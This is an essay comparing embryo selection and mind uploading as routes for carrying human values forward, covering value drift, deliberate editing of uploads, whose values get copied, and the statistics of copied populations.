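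Changes in an upload's values are harder to notice and undo when it runs fast. If an operator checks once a week on an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, it lives about 19 years between checks. When its values drift gradually, there may be no obvious earlier version to restore, and restoring one means losing everything the upload has learned and every friend it has made since. The upload might well regard that as being killed and try to prevent it. Restoring one copy also does not change any others already working elsewhere.

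An enhanced woman can still change in the ordinary way, though nobody can restore her to the person she was at 15, or to the person she would have been with different genes. The medical students became 0.72 SDs more agreeable in about six years, several times the smallest drop that the 390-person groups could detect. Wright and colleagues also cite early evidence that programmes designed to change personality traits can work. But she would have to agree to take part, and someone who cares less about strangers may see no need to.

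Clinics can correct the next generation more easily. They can stop selecting or change the score they use, and most of the earlier variants will still be common among unenhanced people. Reversing selection worked quickly in maize, but in people each generation of reversal would take another 25 or 30 years.

### Altering values on purpose

The tools that let an operator repair an upload also let him corrupt it. A government that wants soldiers who will fire on a crowd can stage the order 1,000 times with copies of one soldier in different states, find the state in which he is most willing to obey, and start every copy from it. A living soldier who obeyed may be deeply ashamed within days, but the copies would restart each day from the chosen state, with no memory of what they had done.

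Shulman thinks a ruler could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with billions of copies of the same saved states and replace them regularly to prevent ideological drift. Every other resident could have one such copy watching them. Earlier tyrannies have had to rely on people who could change their minds. Shulman points out that the same system could uphold a liberal constitution or keep a treaty, but could also produce "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

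For treaties, he proposes that rival powers inspect each other with mixed teams of uploads. Each member could raise the alarm independently, and messages would have to be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. A similar system could also protect the uploads themselves, if several organisations that distrust one another had to approve every edit and each kept its own copy of the original. They could easily check whether a stored copy had been altered by seeing if it matched theirs exactly. But a running upload changes as it learns, so they would have to distinguish tampering from the effects of learning.

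Enhanced people are much harder to alter on purpose than uploaded minds. A government could order clinics to select for obedience, but polygenic scores predict character only weakly, the results would take 20 years, and the children would still learn values from their grandparents. Governments can also indoctrinate adults, but they can't check whether it has worked, return people to their earlier state and try again. Because an enhanced person's thoughts are private, bad changes in their values are hard to notice, but good values are also harder for others to interfere with.

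### A slight loss of concern for strangers

Suppose engineers edit Maria's upload to help her learn faster, and the edit also lowers her concern for strangers by 0.2 standard deviations. She is as fond of her brother as ever and her work has improved, so neither he nor her employer has reason to complain.

A careful operator could still find the change. She might have a stranger write to copies of Maria from before and after the edit, with a small problem on a busy afternoon. Suppose the copies from before the edit stop to help 60% of the time and those from after it 52% of the time. About 600 trials of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each trial lasts ten minutes for Maria, one machine running at 1,000 times human speed could finish them all in 12 minutes. The operator could then go back to the version from before the edit and try another way of speeding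 up Maria's learning.

A less careful operator tests only what customers pay for. He makes the edited Maria the starting point for the next round, and each of the next nine rounds lowers her concern for strangers by another 0.2 SDs. If she began at the average, she ends up below about 98% of people. Even an operator who tests for concern could let this happen if he compares each version only with the one before and treats every small drop as acceptable. The first version may still be in storage, but someone would need a reason to compare the latest version with it.

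Suppose that selecting embryos for intelligence has the same effect on a cohort of children, lowering their average concern for strangers by 0.2 SDs. A randomly chosen member of the cohort would still be more concerned about strangers than a randomly chosen unenhanced person about 44% of the time, and parents and teachers would notice nothing odd. A study with 520 people in each group would probably find the difference once the cohort had grown up, if researchers asked specifically about strangers and compared people of the same age.

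If the study found the loss, clinics could adjust their scores for later embryos. People in the 20 cohorts already born would keep their character, though most would be only slightly less generous than they might have been, and some would be very kind. If nobody ran the study, ten generations of the same loss would change the average person as much as ten rounds of editing changed Maria. Those generations would take more than two centuries, while her ten rounds might take a few weeks. Over that longer period, some people would probably go on having children without selecting them, so researchers could still compare the two groups.

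## Whose values each route carries forward

Either route could preserve people's values perfectly and still carry forward the values of only a few people. The couples who choose embryos and the people whose brains are scanned will not be a random sample of humanity. Parents influence an enhanced child through their genes, the traits they select and the way they raise her. The values of a population of uploads depend mainly on whom engineers scan and how many copies they make of each person.

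### Which parents would select for intelligence

For *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023), Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and could use free, safe screening to select an embryo. The screening would raise their chance of having a child who attends a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. According to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, 38% of the 6,823 respondents said they would probably use it, and 48% had no moral objection. People under 35 and people with more education were more willing to use it.

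Some respondents read that one in ten parents in their position used the service, and others read that nine in ten did. UCLA Anderson Review reports that younger people were especially willing to use it, and more so if many others did. So some parents who would never be the first to use the service might do so once their neighbours had. Willingness also varies between countries. *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* reports that 1,438 people given a similar choice had an average willingness of 57% for embryo selection, 48% for gene editing and 71% for an SAT preparation course for children.

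People's answers also depend on the question. The review describes another American survey, of 1,435 people, in which 72–77% approved of selecting embryos for health but only 30–36% approved of selecting for other traits. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) found that approval was lower and uncertainty higher when people read a list of concerns first. Outright disapproval was only slightly higher, so many people apparently haven't made up their minds.

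*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that the first users may tend to be reckless, overconfident or unscrupulous, because they will have ignored several reasons for caution. A country that allowed enhancement despite international pressure might also defy other rules. *Downside risks of genomic selection*, which Benson-Tilsen wrote as tsvibt (2022), lists transgression among people's intuitive worries about selection, and he thinks such intuitions almost always point to something real. But parents who put up with the expense and discomfort of IVF for their child's sake may be unusually devoted.

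As more parents used enhancement, users as a group would become more like the average parent. Suppose willingness to use enhancement has a correlation of 0.2 with willingness to break rules. The first 5% of parents to use it would then be about 0.41 SDs more willing to break rules than average. Once half of all parents used it, the difference would be 0.16 SDs. If the trait is 40% heritable, their children would inherit differences of about 0.17 and 0.06 SDs, respectively.

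This is one argument for open access. Benson-Tilsen also argues that restricting enhancement to morally good people would be largely infeasible, and that those refused would have good reason to object. But open access doesn't produce equal use. The Americans in Meyer's survey imagined a free service, and their willingness to use it still differed by age and education. Among the Singaporeans, 8% thought IVF itself was morally wrong. People who reject IVF would still have children and teach them their values, but few of those children would be enhanced. If enhanced people came to run most laboratories and governments, these families' values would lose influence even though nobody had excluded them.

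### How loosely families pass on a creed

Parents can choose an embryo, but they have much less control over the child's values. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimates that growing up in the same home accounts for only about 5–25% of the variation in adult personality. Genes have more influence, but even full siblings inherit different combinations.

Genes also account for about half of the variation in adults' attitudes to several political issues, according to twin studies summarised in *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions*. In 2009 Peter Hatemi and colleagues found that home environment explained much of the variation in American teenagers' political attitudes, while genetic influence appeared only in early adulthood, once many had left home.

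Researchers disagree about how much influence parents keep. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* found that the environment parents provide had virtually no effect on how politically active young people were. But *It Runs in the Family*, a study of Swedish adoptees, found that both their origins and their upbringing strongly affected whether they ran for office. The methods answer somewhat different questions, since twin studies divide up all the variation in a population, while adoption studies measure how far children resemble each set of parents. Running for office is also unusual, because a father can show his daughter how to do it without persuading her to join his party.

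A 2021 study by Emily Willoughby and colleagues measured seven attitudes in 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of them, parents influenced their children through both genes and upbringing. Upbringing mattered most for egalitarianism and for whether people were generally left- or right-wing, while genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism. *One way or another…or both* found that the link between parents' and adolescents' inclusive attitudes was the same for sons and daughters, but that fathers' characteristics and family relationships could strengthen it.

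A creed can therefore weaken quickly. Suppose both parents are 2 SDs more devout than average and their children keep half of that difference, a high estimate for many attitudes. The children will average 1 SD above the mean, but only about one in eight will be as devout as their parents, and about one in eight will be less devout than the average person. If the children marry people of average devoutness, the grandchildren will average only a quarter of an SD above the mean.

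Enhancement would do little to tighten this. In the discussion of *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, one participant guesses that parents can currently use genetic effects covering about 20% of what determines IQ, and less for other mental traits. They can shift a trait but can't aim it at a narrow target. Parents would also want different things, with some selecting only against disease and others for as much intelligence as possible.

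### Selecting for good character

Some people want parents to select for kindness as well as intelligence, or at least against cruelty. Empathy is partly heritable, so such selection could have some effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that sperm banks could test donors for traits such as psychopathy and sadism and show women the results. These harmful traits tend to share genetic influences, so selecting against one should reduce the others. The Center expects demand for the tests because most parents want children who are responsible, empathic and kind.

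Too much of a good trait can be harmful. A very trusting person is easy to exploit, and a politician may need some ruthlessness to get anything done. For reasons like these, the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that shifting average personality by more than one or two standard deviations might do more harm than good. It would rather reject only the embryos with the most extreme scores for harmful traits.

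Somebody also has to define good character. In 1963 police in Birmingham, Alabama, arrested hundreds of schoolchildren for marching against segregation, and the school board tried to suspend or expel about a thousand. A geneticist who measured antisocial behaviour by arrests and suspensions would have counted those children as antisocial. People using a polygenic score built from such data could select against courage as well as violence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's own worst case is a regime that selects against all rebellion and independence under the label "antisocial tendencies".

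*The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that parents should have the right to choose their children's genomes without state regulation, with some exceptions. This would make it harder for a government to breed obedient citizens. But a couple could still choose obedience for their own child, and most couples would depend on scores built by others. If one company sold nearly all the kindness scores, the people who wrote its questionnaire would define kindness for millions of families.

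Selecting against cruelty is easier to justify than selecting for virtue, because people with very different beliefs can agree that a child shouldn't enjoy hurting animals. They would agree much less about how obedient, proud or forgiving she should be.

### Whom engineers would scan first

The first uploads might come from any of several groups, each unusual in its own way. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, suggests that many could be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of reviving them later, because it might be easier to get legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains. The few hundred patients so far are a very unusual sample of the dead, since they had to hear of cryonics, believe it might work and arrange to pay for it. Freezing may also have damaged their brains, which makes fidelity errors more likely.

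Dying people would be another obvious source of uploads, and if scanning were expensive, the rich could go first. They might not want many copies. Hanson points out that someone who uploads and refuses to be copied could become effectively immortal, living on investments that grow with the economy. Her money would give her values influence even if she were only one upload among billions.

Employers and investors would choose differently. Hanson expects lenders to seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because copies of someone who will work hard for very little pay are the most likely to repay a loan. He thinks they might use torture or the equivalent of drugs to change uploads' values, though he doesn't advocate it.

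The economist Bryan Caplan asks in Econlib (2016) why uploads wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve their employers without complaint. In a second post a month later, Econlib (2016), he argues that humans will at first control which brains they copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. If neither law nor morality stopped them, they could choose docile people to copy and enslave the copies. They could also threaten a few dozen copies with death to find out what those copies were capable of, then demand as much from all the others.

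If Caplan is right, the employers' values would matter more than the uploads'. A million docile accountants would keep honest books or hide money, depending on what their firm wanted. His argument depends on weak legal protection, and creative work might need people who argue back. But the argument shows how engineers could preserve someone's motives exactly and still produce a population that mostly carries out other people's wishes.

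The Center on Long-Term Risk's proposal to screen the first candidates for malevolence would help only if the tests were hard to fool. It would also give whoever ran the tests a great deal of power, for the same reason that a kindness score gives power to whoever designs it.

### How a few people could supply most of the copies

Hanson's argument that uploads would come from very few people starts from the low cost of copying a trained adult. On his website for *The Age of Em*, he describes training one upload for a job and copying it a million times. A new copy needs no childhood or schooling, so it can start work at once.

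In the 1994 article he explains how this could fill a whole profession with copies of one person. Suppose three equally good contract lawyers have become uploads. The first would accept a copy's life only if it earned $200 a day, the second would accept $80 and the third $25, and all three amounts cover the cost of the computer. While fees are above $25, the third lawyer keeps making copies. As the copies compete for clients, fees fall towards $25 and the other two lawyers stop copying themselves. Most contract lawyers are then copies of the third, who is no better at law but will accept a harder life. A few such people in each profession would be enough to fill it with their copies.

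Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. His later estimates of how many people would be copied are higher. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that most uploads would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* says he expects engineers to scan perhaps as many as a thousand people, each of whom could have billions or trillions of copies.

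He also argues that slowing research on uploading while computers keep improving might make this concentration worse, with most uploads coming from even fewer people. If scanning arrives when computers are already very cheap, the first uploads can run fast and multiply before others can follow. By the time others did, the first uploads would have years of extra experience, and employers would already trust them.

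Several things would work against concentration. Hanson accepts that copies of one person may be at a disadvantage in creative work because they think alike. He also expects an upload with a million copies to try hard to be different from them, including in its values, and says that identical twins raised together differ more than those raised apart. The twin comparison is weak support, because a well-known American study published in 1990 found that twins raised together and twins raised apart were about equally alike in personality.

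### A million children and a million copies

A million enhanced children from many families would have almost as wide a range of values as other people. Even if every couple used the same genetic score for concern for others, the score explained 10% of the variation in that trait, and all the children had identical scores, the trait's standard deviation would still be √0.9, or about 95%, of what it would otherwise be. A million copies of one person would all start with the same values, including the same loyalties and prejudices, though their values would diverge as they had different experiences.

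Choosing the wrong person to upload affects every copy, whereas a bad choice by one couple affects only their child. A faulty genetic score could affect all million children, but usually only slightly.

Sameness also reduces the number of independent judgements. If a million people judge a question and their errors have an average pairwise correlation of *r*, their combined opinion is worth about 1/*r* independent judgements. If the errors of children from different families had a correlation of 0.05 because they share a culture, a million of their judgements would be worth about 20 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8 between copies of one person, a million judgements would be worth about 1.25.

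The table applies these illustrative correlations to four populations of one million each. It assumes that the originals are a random sample and that each has the same number of copies. "Very low concern" means more than 2 SDs below today's average concern for others.

| Who the million are | How many have very low concern | Independent judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced children from many families | About 23,000 | 20 |
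| Copies of 1,000 people | Probably 14,000 to 32,000 | 20 |
| Copies of 30 people | None (a 50% chance), or at least 33,000 | 13 |
| Copies of one person | None (a 98% chance), or all of them | 1.25 |

Copying isn't a serious problem in itself if engineers scan enough people. A million uploads copied from a thousand people would preserve almost as much independent judgement as a million separate families, provided the copies were divided fairly evenly among the originals. If one of the thousand supplied half of all the copies, the million uploads would provide only about as much independent judgement as four people.

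The difference matters when people make decisions together. If 21 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 83% of the time. But 21 equally accurate copies who always agree are right only 60% of the time. Hanson suggests that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification, because otherwise someone who could afford enough copies could outvote a city.

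There is also a case for copying a single original. If all million copies came from the trusted judge and the scan were accurate, each would be as fair as she is, whereas the million children would include thousands of people with little concern for anyone. Choosing the original carefully could easily reduce the risk below the 2.3% that comes with choosing at random. But if the choice were wrong, there would be no decent majority to restrain the copies.

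### If one generation never leaves

Enhanced children eventually take over from their parents, but uploads might never hand over to anyone. Those who can afford backups could be nearly immortal, as Hanson points out, and would have few children.

He doesn't expect every upload to keep learning forever. On The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that a typical upload would live through a century in about a month and then retire, because its mind would have become too fragile to compete with younger workers. Employers could replace it with a copy saved before it aged. A woman scanned at 40 in 2090 could therefore start work again in 2190 with the outlook she had when she was scanned.

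Some people would welcome uploading because it could keep the same people around. A generation that has lived through a terrible war may be more careful than its grandchildren about starting another. Countries would also be more likely to keep their promises if the people who made them were still in charge. And anyone who thinks today's values are good has a reason to preserve the people who hold them, since families pass on their values imperfectly.

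The case for replacement is that people die without correcting their mistakes. In a 2020 paper, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined Americans' answers to 183 survey questions over several years. On most questions, people seemed to have settled views that they returned to after temporary changes. If adults rarely change their minds for good, much moral change has to come from younger people.

But some adults change their minds. In 1959, 67% of the Swiss men who voted rejected giving women the vote in national elections. In 1971, 66% approved it. Perhaps a quarter of the voters in 1971 had been too young to vote the first time. Even if all of them voted yes and everyone they replaced had voted no, their votes would explain only about 25 points of the 33-point rise. The rest must have come from older men who changed their minds, or from changes in who voted. Uploads who kept learning could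 change in the same way, but if employers kept restarting copies from an old file, each new copy would have to be persuaded again.

Replacement is biased toward the values of parents who have more children. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. Such a group could maintain its size even if seven of every nine children left. Enhanced people might have small families, as many well-educated people do now, and their values could then become less common even if all their children shared them.

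Enhancement might also slow the turnover of generations. Parents could select for long life as well as intelligence, and people who stayed vigorous until 120 might keep their jobs and offices for decades longer. Uploads could make room for new generations if the law limited how many copies each person could have and reserved places for newly scanned people. This would also require people to keep raising children who could be scanned.
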